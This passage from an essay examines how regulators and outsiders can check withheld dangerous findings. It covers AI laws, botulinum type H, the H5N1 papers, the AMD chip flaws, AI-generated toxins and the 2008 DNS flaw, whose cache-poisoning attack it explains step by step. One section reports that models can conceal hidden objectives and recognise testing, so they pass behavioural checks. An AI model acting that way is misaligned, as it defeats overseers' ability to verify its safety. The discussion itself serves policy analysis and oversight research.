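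These powers may be weakest where a developer withholds the most. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the AI Act isn't explicit about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. The accompanying code of practice is clearer and calls for developers to describe how they use a model to build or test others, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

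California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late to warn anyone.

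The developer may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. It must describe, where it can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. This makes the redactions easier to interpret, because readers know that the removed information exists and that a court or regulator may later be able to ask for it.

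SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The wording seems to cover exaggeration as well as concealment, so SB 53 is one of the few laws that could punish a developer for inventing a danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals Anthropic's average revenue every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

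The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework. Delaney and colleagues note that developers in California and New York must describe their precautions and follow their own plans, whatever those plans are. A regulator can therefore catch a company breaking its plan more easily than it can object to a weak plan.

Two other California bills concern who checks developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private organisations certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Certification could bring in expertise that the state lacks, but certifiers would compete for developers' business, and a lenient certifier might attract the most clients. A register would at least help the public find out who had approved what.

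The White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, also provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. A signatory that hires a lenient auditor would look much the same to outsiders as one that hires a strict auditor.

### Dangers that tests can miss

Even a regulator with full legal powers may be unable to verify the matters a law covers. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a law relies on and the access independent checkers actually have. They compared 21 laws, agreements and voluntary frameworks, and judged that existing methods of structured access could close the EU's gap, but that SB 53 relies on a kind of access independent checkers don't currently have. These judgements depend partly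 on their view of what checkers ought to be able to obtain.

Their main argument is that it is much harder to show that a model has no hidden objectives than to show that it can break into a network. A developer can have the model break into a network while the regulator watches, but a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the problem worse.

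A regulator can therefore more easily catch a developer that overstates an ability than one that understates a danger. If Anthropic had invented Mythos Preview's hacking ability, a demonstration would probably have exposed the false claim, but a developer that overlooked or concealed a model's tendency to deceive could pass many demonstrations.

Seth and Sankarapu want checkers to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. In one experiment they cite, researchers who did this caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. This required the model's internal data, which independent checkers usually can't demand. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that such methods aren't yet mature enough to be sufficient on their own.

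### The Medicare portal and the limits of voluntary reporting

OpenAI learned in August 2026 about a breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the website for the country's public health insurance scheme. It reported the breach on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. Unless Australian officials had detected the breach themselves, they could not investigate it or warn anybody during that time.

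Deadlines elsewhere are shorter than the longest of those delays. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI would have missed the 15-day limit if it had learned of the breach before 26 August. New York's limit will be 72 hours, which OpenAI would have missed in any case.

But neither law would necessarily have helped Australia. Both require reports to American officials, and both define reportable incidents mainly by their connection to death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a breach of a foreign government's website may not qualify. A duty to notify the victim would have been more useful here.

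When a developer announces a withheld finding, a regulator at least knows what to ask about, but in this case a regulator without its own information would not have known to ask. A regulator also can't tell from the late report how many other incidents developers never reported.

### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees can tell a regulator that evidence exists, so the regulator can make a specific demand for it. When staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report a specific and substantial danger, SB 53 protects them if they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. Since August, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act.

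California's protection may not cover contractors, or engineers outside the safety teams who come across a worrying result. Staff also have to judge whether a danger is specific and substantial, and someone with only part of the evidence may reasonably hesitate to report it.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning the Pentagon official dismissed, took his concerns to the public. Constantin reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of promoting the company's valuation. His posts reached more than 100 million people in days, and researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI supported him. But he was describing what people at these companies believe, and a single test result sent to the attorney general, with the name of the file that contained it, would have given a regulator much more to investigate.

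### Staff and secure rooms

Some agencies can probably use the evidence they receive. AISI already runs its own tests, although it needs developers' consent for access. In the United States, the June order makes the National Security Agency responsible for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The agency already has secure facilities and specialists in computer attacks.

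State agencies are in a weaker position. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It can log reports and notice when one is late, but to tell whether a developer's summary is accurate, it would need staff who could have done the assessment themselves. Such people are scarce, and developers pay them far more than most governments can. Bengio and colleagues observe that rapid AI development makes it harder for institutions to build this capacity.

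The volume of evidence could overwhelm even a capable agency. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 software flaws to maintainers. If checking each one took an hour, one reviewer would need about three years. A regulator would have to check a sample, and it should choose the sample itself.

Storing such evidence creates another hazard, because a government file of several thousand unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. An agency without secure systems should inspect the material at the developer's offices and take away only its conclusions. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend putting details of a company's defences against its own staff in a confidential annex, since publishing them could help a malicious employee.

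Classified testing protects the evidence well, but the public still can't check the findings. If the National Security Agency finds that a model is dangerous and classifies the results, outsiders have to decide whether to trust the agency, just as they had to decide whether to trust the developer.

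## What later disclosure showed in biology and chip security

Sometimes a government agency asks outsiders to trust it. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years, from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin, made by bacteria, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack. Barash and Arnon called the new toxin type H and said that no available antitoxin neutralised it. They therefore withheld its genetic sequence, and the Journal of Infectious Diseases waived its rule that authors must publish such data.

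Other specialists objected. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could assess the claim without the bacteria or the data. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School wondered whether type H was just a hybrid of known types. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that when Rummel asked for the sequence, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would help anyone make a weapon.

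The idea of withholding the sequence came from Arnon, though a reader could easily have thought that the department, federal agencies and the journal had each independently supported it. The department told the media that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, then admitted that this was untrue. The journal's editors mentioned in an editorial that Arnon had consulted several agencies, but he had encouraged them to write an editorial supporting him, partly because it would be useful if anyone demanded the sequence under California's public records law.

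Federal officials wanted a live sample of the bacteria so they could test the stockpiled antitoxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for one in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

In December 2014, NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* reported that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence that month, after consulting the CDC. In June 2015, Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin published the full study in the Journal of Infectious Diseases. They found that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F and that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it completely.

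Maslanka told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre and news service at the University of Minnesota, that the Californians might have used a weaker military antitoxin. That was a guess, and it can't be the whole explanation, because they had also tried the CDC's separate antitoxins for each known type, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than they do the standard toxins. The Californians may have reported their tests accurately but drawn too broad a conclusion from them.

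Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* calls type H "a false alarm". That is a fair verdict on the need for secrecy, but the toxin was real, and scientists were still arguing in 2019 about how to classify it.

### The cost of checking late

Once the CDC had the bacteria, it needed less than a year to show that the antitoxin worked. If it had received them in 2011 and worked as quickly, it would have known by about the end of 2012, well before Barash and Arnon published. Rummel also pointed out that laboratories could not identify patients poisoned by this toxin in the meantime, because they did not have even part of the sequence.

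The delay would have done the most harm if Barash and Arnon had been right, because the United States would have had no working antitoxin and its scientists would have lost more than two years they could have spent developing one.

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, assessed the case in a commentary published with the 2015 study. He praised the Californians for taking the risk of misuse seriously, and the journal for warning people without publishing the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, and that vetted researchers could have received the sequence in confidence. He suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that its owners agree to release it by a fixed date, to prevent scientists from using secrecy against competitors.

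One of the journal's reviewers had recommended instead waiting a year or two for a countermeasure and then publishing everything. The reviewer agreed that publishing the sequence immediately was too risky, but saw little value in the paper without it. Waiting would have spared readers a claim they couldn't check, but it would also have left them without a warning, which would have mattered more if the antitoxins had really failed.

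### The bird flu papers

Keim's former board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), had faced a harder case in late 2011, when it read two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for people.

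In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted to tell people that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, without showing anyone how to make such a virus. The journals held the papers back.

Unlike Rummel and Johnson, the board's members could read material that the public could not, but many of them still seem to have misunderstood how deadly the viruses were. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, describes months in which the media, scientific groups and the board thought the studies had created a virus that might kill millions of people. In January, Kawaoka wrote that his virus had not killed the ferrets. In February, Fouchier said his had not been highly lethal to ferrets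 that caught it through the air, although high doses placed directly in the lungs had killed ferrets. He later said his original paper had included this information, but not clearly enough.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors, and considered a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the virus's spread in nature. It then voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications.

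The 12 thought neither paper would soon enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They also expected the findings to help scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating. The other six thought Fouchier's paper could be misused in the near term, and that his virus appeared as harmful as the strain it came from. They doubted the findings would soon be of much use to people watching for outbreaks.

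Michael Osterholm, one of the six, argued that lower lethality didn't make publication safe. In West Hawaii Today's *Lab-engineers bird flu virus may be less deadling than thought*, he said that a virus 20 times less deadly than wild H5N1 would still cause a worse pandemic than the one in 1918, which killed about 2% of the people it infected. This is true only if wild H5N1 kills more than 40% of the people it infects. About 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, but doctors may have missed many mild cases. The hidden pages were about ferrets, so they couldn't show what share of infected people die.

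Osterholm also complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the meeting, that its agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP, the centre that Osterholm directed, reported the response in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Amy Patterson of the NIH said that members had received a draft agenda on 21 March and that her office could find no comments from him. So Osterholm had a chance to object, but that doesn't show that the speakers were balanced. Outsiders can't judge the balance well because the meeting was closed, but they can read the minority's reasons, which the board published alongside the majority's.

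Both papers appeared in full later in 2012. The board's majority and minority had agreed that no good system existed for sharing sensitive findings only with people who needed them. This was a real problem, since the Californians were already refusing to share their toxin with other laboratories.

### CTS Labs and the AMD flaws

A claimant with an obvious financial motive can still have real evidence. On 13 March 2018, CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security company, announced 13 vulnerabilities in processors made by AMD. It had given AMD less than 24 hours' notice instead of the usual 90 days. CTS Labs published a website and a white paper that gave the flaws names such as Ryzenfall, but it withheld the technical details, saying attackers could use them.

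CTS Labs said in a legal disclaimer that it might have an economic interest in the share prices of companies it wrote about. Half an hour after its report came out, Viceroy Research, a financial firm that had bet on AMD's shares falling, published an "obituary" that declared AMD worth nothing. Viceroy said an anonymous source had sent it the report, and both firms denied working together. Vice's *Can AMD Vulnerabilities Be Used to Game the Stock Market?* found no evidence that they had. AMD's share price fell only about 1%, from $11.51 to $11.40.

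Many experts were scornful. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, mocked the advisory for essentially warning that replacing a computer's basic software with an evil version might cause a security problem. In *Israeli Security Company Attacks AMD by Publishing Zero-Day Exploits*, Schneier called the company irresponsible and the flaws "kind of meh", and was pleased that critical stories outnumbered favourable ones. Tom's Hardware described a "catch-22 of credibility" in which journalists couldn't examine the flaws and CTS Labs had no track record to justify giving it the benefit of the doubt.

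But the flaws were real. CTS Labs had paid another security company, Trail of Bits, to check them before the announcement, reportedly for $16,000. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the attack code worked on the hardware the company tested. The payment is a reason for caution, but Trail of Bits also published two points unfavorable to its client. It had advised CTS Labs to report the flaws through an official coordinating body, and it saw no immediate risk to most users.

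Check Point, a security company that took no payment, confirmed two of the flaws but didn't have the hardware to test the rest. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) added that the original report might have misrepresented how an attacker could use the flaws. On 20 March, a week after the announcement, AMD accepted that all the reported issues were real.

The dispute then moved to severity. AMD stressed that an attacker would first need administrator access, which already gives nearly complete control of a computer. CTS Labs replied that AMD had built the affected security processor partly to protect data from administrators, so a flaw in it could defeat that purpose. This is a good argument, and Trail of Bits agreed that an attacker could use the flaws to hide from security software and survive a reinstallation of the operating system. But the argument doesn't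 justify CTS Labs' earlier claim to journalists that the flaws were probably "as bad as it gets in the world of security".

Trail of Bits also thought most attackers couldn't use the flaws even if its client, CTS Labs, published every detail, because building the tools would take too much work. If so, CTS Labs had less reason for secrecy and could have shown more of its evidence at little risk to most users, though a well-funded government might still have benefited.

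CTS Labs had justified the short notice by saying that AMD would need many months, perhaps a year, to fix the flaws. AMD promised fixes within weeks. SearchSecurity later reported that AMD said it had sent patches to partner companies within about 30 days, while CTS Labs complained that nobody had released any. Both could be right, since the partners still had to test the patches before users received them. But AMD's progress suggests that the usual 90 days' notice would have been useful.

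### A list of molecules that nobody has opened

In March 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in a short article, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, that software for finding medicines had generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. The candidates included VX, a known nerve agent, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers kept the results "under lock and key", and outsiders still can't check the claim.

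Readers could assess some of the background. The article named its two peer reviewers and disclosed that two of its four authors worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the company that owned the software. Urbina and colleagues also included a chart of the molecules' toxicity, but the values were predicted, not measured. Readers could not tell how many of the new molecules were actually poisonous, whether anyone could make them, or whether they would be stable enough to use.

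VX is toxic, so its presence shows that the software could find at least one real nerve agent, but it is weak evidence about the other molecules. A program that picks the most extreme predictions from a large number of molecules also tends to pick those with the largest errors. The published chart would look the same whether none of the candidates were as dangerous as predicted or one in a thousand were, which would mean 40 new poisons.

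Some coverage dropped the distinction. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) wrote of "deadly designs", though it also called the new compounds only potentially more toxic. Chris von Csefalvay, a critic who also hadn't seen the list, responded in April, calling AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarking that the world already had enough such agents. His remark raises a fair question about severity, because a new poison adds little danger if an attacker could more easily make an old one.

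The claim still reached policymakers. In July 2024, Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author, spoke about the work at a US government seminar on chemical security. A general warning there that drug-discovery software could be misused may well have been worthwhile, and it doesn't depend on how many of the 40,000 predictions are correct.

Testing the molecules would mean making them, which could be as dangerous as publishing the list. A safer check would be to test how accurately the software predicts the toxicity of known compounds it was not trained on. This would not confirm any particular candidate, but it would help readers judge how much to trust the total.

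### Where the claims held up

| Case | Existence | Severity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum type H | Real toxin | Much lower than claimed, since an existing antitoxin works | Hybrid of known types, with its classification still in dispute in 2019 |
| H5N1 studies | Real viruses | Lower than many people believed, with the board divided over the remaining risk | Showed for the first time that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals |
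| AMD flaws | Real flaws | Little immediate risk to most users, though CTS Labs disagreed | New examples of a familiar kind of flaw |
| Toxic molecules | VX is real, but nobody outside has confirmed the new candidates | Unknown | Unknown |

In all three cases that outsiders could examine, the danger turned out to be smaller than people first thought. Reviewers also lowered many of the severity ratings for Claude Mythos Preview's findings. But three cases are very few. Even if only half of all claims about withheld findings overstated severity, three picked at random would all do so one time in eight. These three are also well known partly because people argued about them, so they probably include more than their share of exaggerations. In 2008, by contrast, experts who doubted a warning about DNS, the internet's address system, accepted that the flaw was serious once they learned the details.

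The corrections also differed in size. The botulinum result removed the stated reason for secrecy altogether. But six members of the biosecurity board still opposed publishing Fouchier's data after learning that his virus was less deadly than many had believed, and AMD still had to fix its processors. A precaution may therefore still be necessary even if review shows that a finding is less severe than claimed.

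The table probably overstates how often claimed findings exist. Someone who has found nothing has no bacteria, manuscript or code to hand over, so outsiders are less likely to examine the claim.

Correcting the claimed severity of these findings did not require anyone to publish dangerous details. The CDC tested the toxin before its sequence became public, Fouchier and Kawaoka only had to report what happened to the ferrets, and disclosing that the chip attacks required administrator access would not meaningfully help attackers.

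## The DNS flaw of 2008 and the briefing of its doubters

In 2008, Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, warned of a flaw he had found in DNS and asked the public to take his word for it for a month. The experts who doubted the warning changed their minds because he explained the flaw to them in confidence. Less than two weeks after that briefing, the company of one of those experts accidentally published the details.

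The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. Most people's computers leave this work to a name server that their internet provider runs. The name server asks other servers for the address, then stores the answer for a period that the domain's owner sets, often a day. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets the name server to store a false address. Everyone who relies on that server then goes to the attacker's machine instead of, say, their bank's.

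### How the attack worked

When a name server asks a question, it attaches a random transaction number, one of 65,536, and accepts the first reply with the same number. An attacker who can't see the number has to guess it. But the attacker can prompt the server to look something up, and can send many forged replies before the real one arrives. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, gave the example of 100 forged replies, which succeed about once in 655 attempts. The attacker has an even chance of success after *n* attempts, where

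$$1-\left(1-\frac{100}{65{,}536}\right)^{n}=\frac{1}{2}$$

This gives *n* ≈ 454.

The 454 attempts used to take a long time because, after each failure, the server stored the true address and didn't look it up again until the stored copy expired. If the copy lasted a day, the attacker needed about 15 months.

Kaminsky's attack removed the wait. The attacker asks for 1.example.com, then 2.example.com, and so on. The server has no stored answer for these names, so it has to look up each one, which gives the attacker another chance to forge a reply. A false address for 83.example.com is useless in itself, but the forged reply can also refer the server to www.example.com and supply a false address for that. The server stores this address because it accepts extra information about the same domain. If the real reply takes 20 milliseconds, 454 attempts take about nine seconds. Kaminsky's own tests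 took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). An attacker could also use this method to intercept email, including password-reset links.

The remedy was to make each server send its questions from a random port, a second number that a reply has to match. With about 16,384 ports to choose from, an attacker needs roughly 7.4 million attempts for an even chance of success. At the same speed, the attack takes about 41 hours instead of nine seconds, and somebody might notice the flood of forged replies. This was only a stopgap. In August, somebody beat a patched server in ten hours. Paul Vixie, then president of the non-profit organisation that made the most widely used DNS software, replied in *DNS attacks evolve* (Vixie, 2008) that theory had predicted as much.

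### From March to July

Kaminsky found the flaw early in 2008 while looking for a faster way to deliver video. He phoned Vixie, explained it in 20 seconds and spent another 20 answering objections. Vixie told him never to repeat it over an unsecured phone.

*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) gives the timeline kept by CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. A few people learned of the problem by 19 March, and vendors met at Microsoft on 31 March. Boing Boing's *How Dan Kaminsky broke and fixed DNS* (2008) describes Kaminsky compromising a server in under ten seconds while experts watched. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors, first with a survey that gave no details and later with a technical description.

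Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, so the group chose a patch that would disguise the problem. The vendors released their versions together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, asked researchers not to speculate about it publicly for 30 days, and promised to explain it on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

### The doubters and the phone call

The disguise worked partly by making the finding look old. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had built random ports into his own DNS program years earlier, so an expert who saw the fix but didn't know the flaw could reasonably think there was nothing new. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote that if random ports were the fix, "we already knew you were vulnerable", according to Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008). *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS* (McMillan, 2008) reports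 that a blogger at the SANS Internet Storm Center wondered whether somebody had disclosed the same flaw three years before.

Other doubters disliked the publicity. Dino Dai Zovi, another security researcher, thought that so much attention with so little detail suggested a vested interest. The timing was also ideal for promoting Kaminsky's talk.

The patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls, and administrators complained that they had to weigh this disruption against a danger nobody would describe. Richard Bejtlich wrote on the Dailydave mailing list that people who advised management could not tell their executives to "trust Dan".

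Kaminsky admitted he was breaking the rules by boasting about an attack without giving enough information to check it. Within two days of the announcement, he explained the flaw by phone to Ptacek and Dai Zovi. Ptacek then told people to patch their servers and wrote, "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong." He said the attack built on earlier research but made cache poisoning extremely easy.

Ptacek's retraction was persuasive because he had been hostile. The earlier listener gives a claim a 43% chance of being true. If a friend of the claimant, after a briefing, would endorse 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, the friend's endorsement raises the listener's belief to 57%. A hostile critic might be too stubborn to endorse more than 70% of true claims, but would endorse only 5% of false ones. The critic's endorsement raises the listener's belief to 91%.

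Ptacek also had a reputation to lose. The promised date made his retraction more credible, because if Kaminsky had turned up at Black Hat with nothing, Ptacek would have been embarrassed along with him.

The briefing changed the critics' minds about the flaw but not about Kaminsky's conduct. On 19 July, Ptacek complained on the same mailing list about the "massive wave of press" before the talk. In August, Dai Zovi presented Kaminsky with a mock award for the most overhyped bug. They still disliked the publicity, so they evidently hadn't become his supporters, which makes their agreement about the flaw more believable.

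The suspicion that Kaminsky had repackaged older work was partly right. Vixie (2009), in *Dan Kaminsky*, credited a 1993 thesis by Christoph Schuba with first describing the guessing attack. Vixie had paid it little attention because a server's stored answers left attackers with too few tries. Kaminsky found a way around that limit, which turned a known but impractical attack into one that took seconds.

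David Dagon, a DNS researcher at Georgia Tech, offered an argument for people who hadn't been briefed. He said it wasn't plausible that the world's DNS vendors would have released and announced patches together for no reason. Dagon had been briefed, but people didn't have to take his word for it, because anyone could see the patches.

The argument is weaker because the companies did not judge the danger independently. McMillan mentions 16 companies in the original group, and they all heard from the same man. A company might also join in simply to avoid being the only one without a patch. The chance that all 16 were fooled is therefore probably higher than the 1 in 65,536 that would apply if each had an even and independent chance of being fooled. The joint release is good evidence that the vendors saw a real danger, but weaker evidence that the danger was new, since they could have been belatedly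 fixing a known flaw.

### The leak of 21 July

Halvar Flake, a German reverse-engineering expert, published the first good guess at the flaw. In Flake (2008), *DNS Speculation*, he said he had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS. He suggested that an attacker could look up a series of invented names and forge replies that gave a false address for someone else's server. He added that this was "almost certainly wrong" and invited corrections. Wilson, in *Kaminsky to Give More Info on Super-Secret DNS Flaw*, writes that several experts thought the guess was right and that Kaminsky reportedly called it "close".

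The same day, *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008) appeared on the blog of Matasano, Ptacek's company. The post confirmed that Flake had figured out the flaw, and it explained the attack step by step. The company soon removed it, but copies had already spread. Prince (2008), in *Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally*, quotes Ptacek's apology, in which he said the post had gone up in error.

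Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, concluded that Ptacek had drafted the explanation for August and that somebody else had published it by mistake. He also thought the apology did further harm, because it showed attackers which of the many guesses on the internet was correct. If there were 20 plausible guesses and an attacker needed a day to test each, finding the right one would take ten or eleven days on average, but only one day after an insider had confirmed it. Denying wrong guesses would also shorten the search. Anyone who knows such a secret therefore has to refuse to comment on any guess, even an implausible one.

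Working attack code appeared on 23 July in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, and more followed the next day. By 30 July, CERT had confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. In one of the first attacks, somebody took over some of AT&T's servers and showed people a fake Google page full of the attacker's own advertisements.

Every briefing adds another person who could leak. If 150 organisations each independently have a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one does is 78%. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, was amazed that the details had stayed secret for so long. Telling two more people with the same 1% chance would raise the total by less than half a percentage point, but a critic with a blog is riskier than most vendors. Because Ptacek wrote publicly, his retraction was valuable, but he also had a reason to have an article ready for the day the secret came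 out. Kaminsky could have asked the people he briefed to write nothing down until August, which would have prevented this accident.

The secret was at risk even without the leak. Kaminsky later said that the first outsider had found the flaw in about two days. Jackson (2008), in *DNS May Be Patched but Danger Still Lurks*, quotes Kaminsky's conclusion that "all patches can be reverse engineered". That apparently includes this patch, which experts had chosen because it could disguise the flaw.

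### How many servers remained vulnerable

Several groups measured how quickly people installed the patch:

| What they measured | Vulnerable at first | Around the leak | A month after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers (Faber) | 70% | 47% after the first weekend, then little change | 20–25% |
| Servers (Faber) | 62% | About 45% | 25% |
| Visitors to Kaminsky's test page (Prince) | 86% | 52% by 24 July | – |
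| Busy Austrian name servers (Lendl) | – | 66%, then 62% six days later | – |
| The same, weighted by number of queries (Lendl) | – | 50%, then 42% six days later | – |

The 45% for servers is an estimate based on Faber's rates of improvement, which were about ten percentage points in the first week and eight in each later week. *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* (Prince, 2008) reports figures from Kaminsky's test page, but these are less representative because people chose to visit the page, and those who had patched may have been more eager to check.

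The Austrian figures are better for comparing the days before and after the leak. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, used logs from a server for Austrian domains to see which name servers sent queries from varying ports. On 4 July, before the announcement, only about 15% seemed to do so. Lendl's (2008) update to *Patching Nameservers* added data up to 27 July, six days after the leak. By then, the share of busy servers still unpatched had fallen by only four percentage points, although the busiest ones had improved more.

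Some administrators had complained to Kaminsky that they couldn't get the resources to patch without knowing the bug. In Boing Boing's *Kaminsky on the net-shaking DNS bug* (2008), he answered, "Well you know the bug now." If missing details had been the main obstacle, patching should have sped up sharply after 21 July. Lendl found only modest progress, and Faber's server figures kept improving by about eight points a week, as before. Some administrators may well have been waiting for the details, but most of those who hadn't patched probably had other reasons.

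*25% Of DNS Servers Still Vulnerable To Kaminsky Flaw* (Claburn, 2008) reports a November survey in which one in four DNS servers still didn't use random ports. eWeek's *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* gives reasons from another study. More than 45% of respondents lacked staff or other resources, 30% didn't know about the flaw, and 24% felt they lacked expertise. The details had been public for months by then, so these answers can't show how many people had doubted Kaminsky in July, but they do show that a warning can convince experts and still fail to reach the people who have to act on it.

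### Was the request for silence reasonable?

Kaminsky withheld the details and asked other researchers not to discuss their own guesses. People often confuse the two. Flake supported withholding the details and objected only to the request.

He argued that if an ordinary security researcher would need *N* days to work out the flaw, a clever criminal with money at stake might need only *N*/4. Public speculation would at least reveal roughly how large *N* was. Without it, administrators might believe they had 30 days when they had four, or one. "We are not buying anybody time", he wrote. The outsider's time of about two days supports his estimate. A criminal of equal ability could have had the attack ready by 10 July, when most servers were still vulnerable.

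Some also objected on principle to the request not to speculate about the flaw. Bejtlich thought the request would attract the attention it was meant to avoid. Ptacek, although he already knew what the flaw was, objected to silencing researchers who might find it independently. Dave Aitel, the mailing list's moderator, saw many reasons to investigate the flaw and no reason not to.

Vixie asked Bejtlich whether he would have preferred full publication on the first day, which would have given attackers the details before anyone could patch. He also defended researchers' right to decide who learns of their findings, because those who expected to lose that control would be less willing to share. These are strong arguments for withholding the details but weaker ones for expecting others to stay silent, because Flake owed Kaminsky nothing and had worked out his guess from public information.

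The better case for silence rests on what happened after the leak. Attack code appeared within two days, and CERT confirmed attacks within nine. Faber's timeline lists no attacks before the leak. It also includes messages from underground chat channels, where somebody greeted the July announcement with "haha nice" but nobody posted the explanation until 22 July. A skilled attacker could have used the flaw without CERT noticing. Still, most attackers seem to have waited for somebody else to work it out, and Flake's argument covers only clever criminals who could do that themselves.

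Without the leak, administrators patching at Faber's rate of eight percentage points a week would have protected about another 18% of servers in the 16 days that remained before the planned disclosure. Faber concluded that 30 days would have been long enough and that the early disclosure led to attacks before people had finished patching. Kaminsky told reporters he was glad administrators had had at least 13 days, according to VentureBeat.

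Kaminsky could have answered much of Flake's objection without inviting public guesses. The danger Flake described came from administrators thinking they had a month. Kaminsky could have asked researchers not to publish for 30 days while telling administrators to assume that some attackers would know the flaw by the end of the week.

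## Sealed deposits and cryptographic commitments

Kaminsky could convince his doubters only by telling them his secret, which then leaked through one of their companies. Scientists have long had a more modest option, which is to keep a finding secret in a way that lets them prove later that they knew it on a certain date.

In 1610 Galileo saw what he took to be a smaller body on each side of Saturn. He wanted to keep observing without losing the credit, so he sent out a string of 37 jumbled letters. Months later he gave the solution, Latin for "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he explained that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs.

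An anagram keeps a secret poorly because a reader may solve it, and it doesn't commit the author to one meaning. Johannes Kepler rearranged all 37 of Galileo's letters into a greeting to the twin companions of Mars, and concluded that Mars had two moons. If somebody had found moons around Mars before Galileo revealed his own solution, Galileo could have claimed that he already knew about them. His intended solution said that Saturn was triple, but he was seeing its rings. The anagram was good evidence that he had observed something by 1610, but not that he had understood it.

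### Wolfgang Doeblin's letter

A sealed deposit is a document that someone leaves, unread, with a trusted body to show later that it existed on the date of deposit. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed letters since the eighteenth century. It numbers and dates each one, then keeps it closed until the author or the author's heirs ask for it. After a hundred years, the academy may open the letter without a request.

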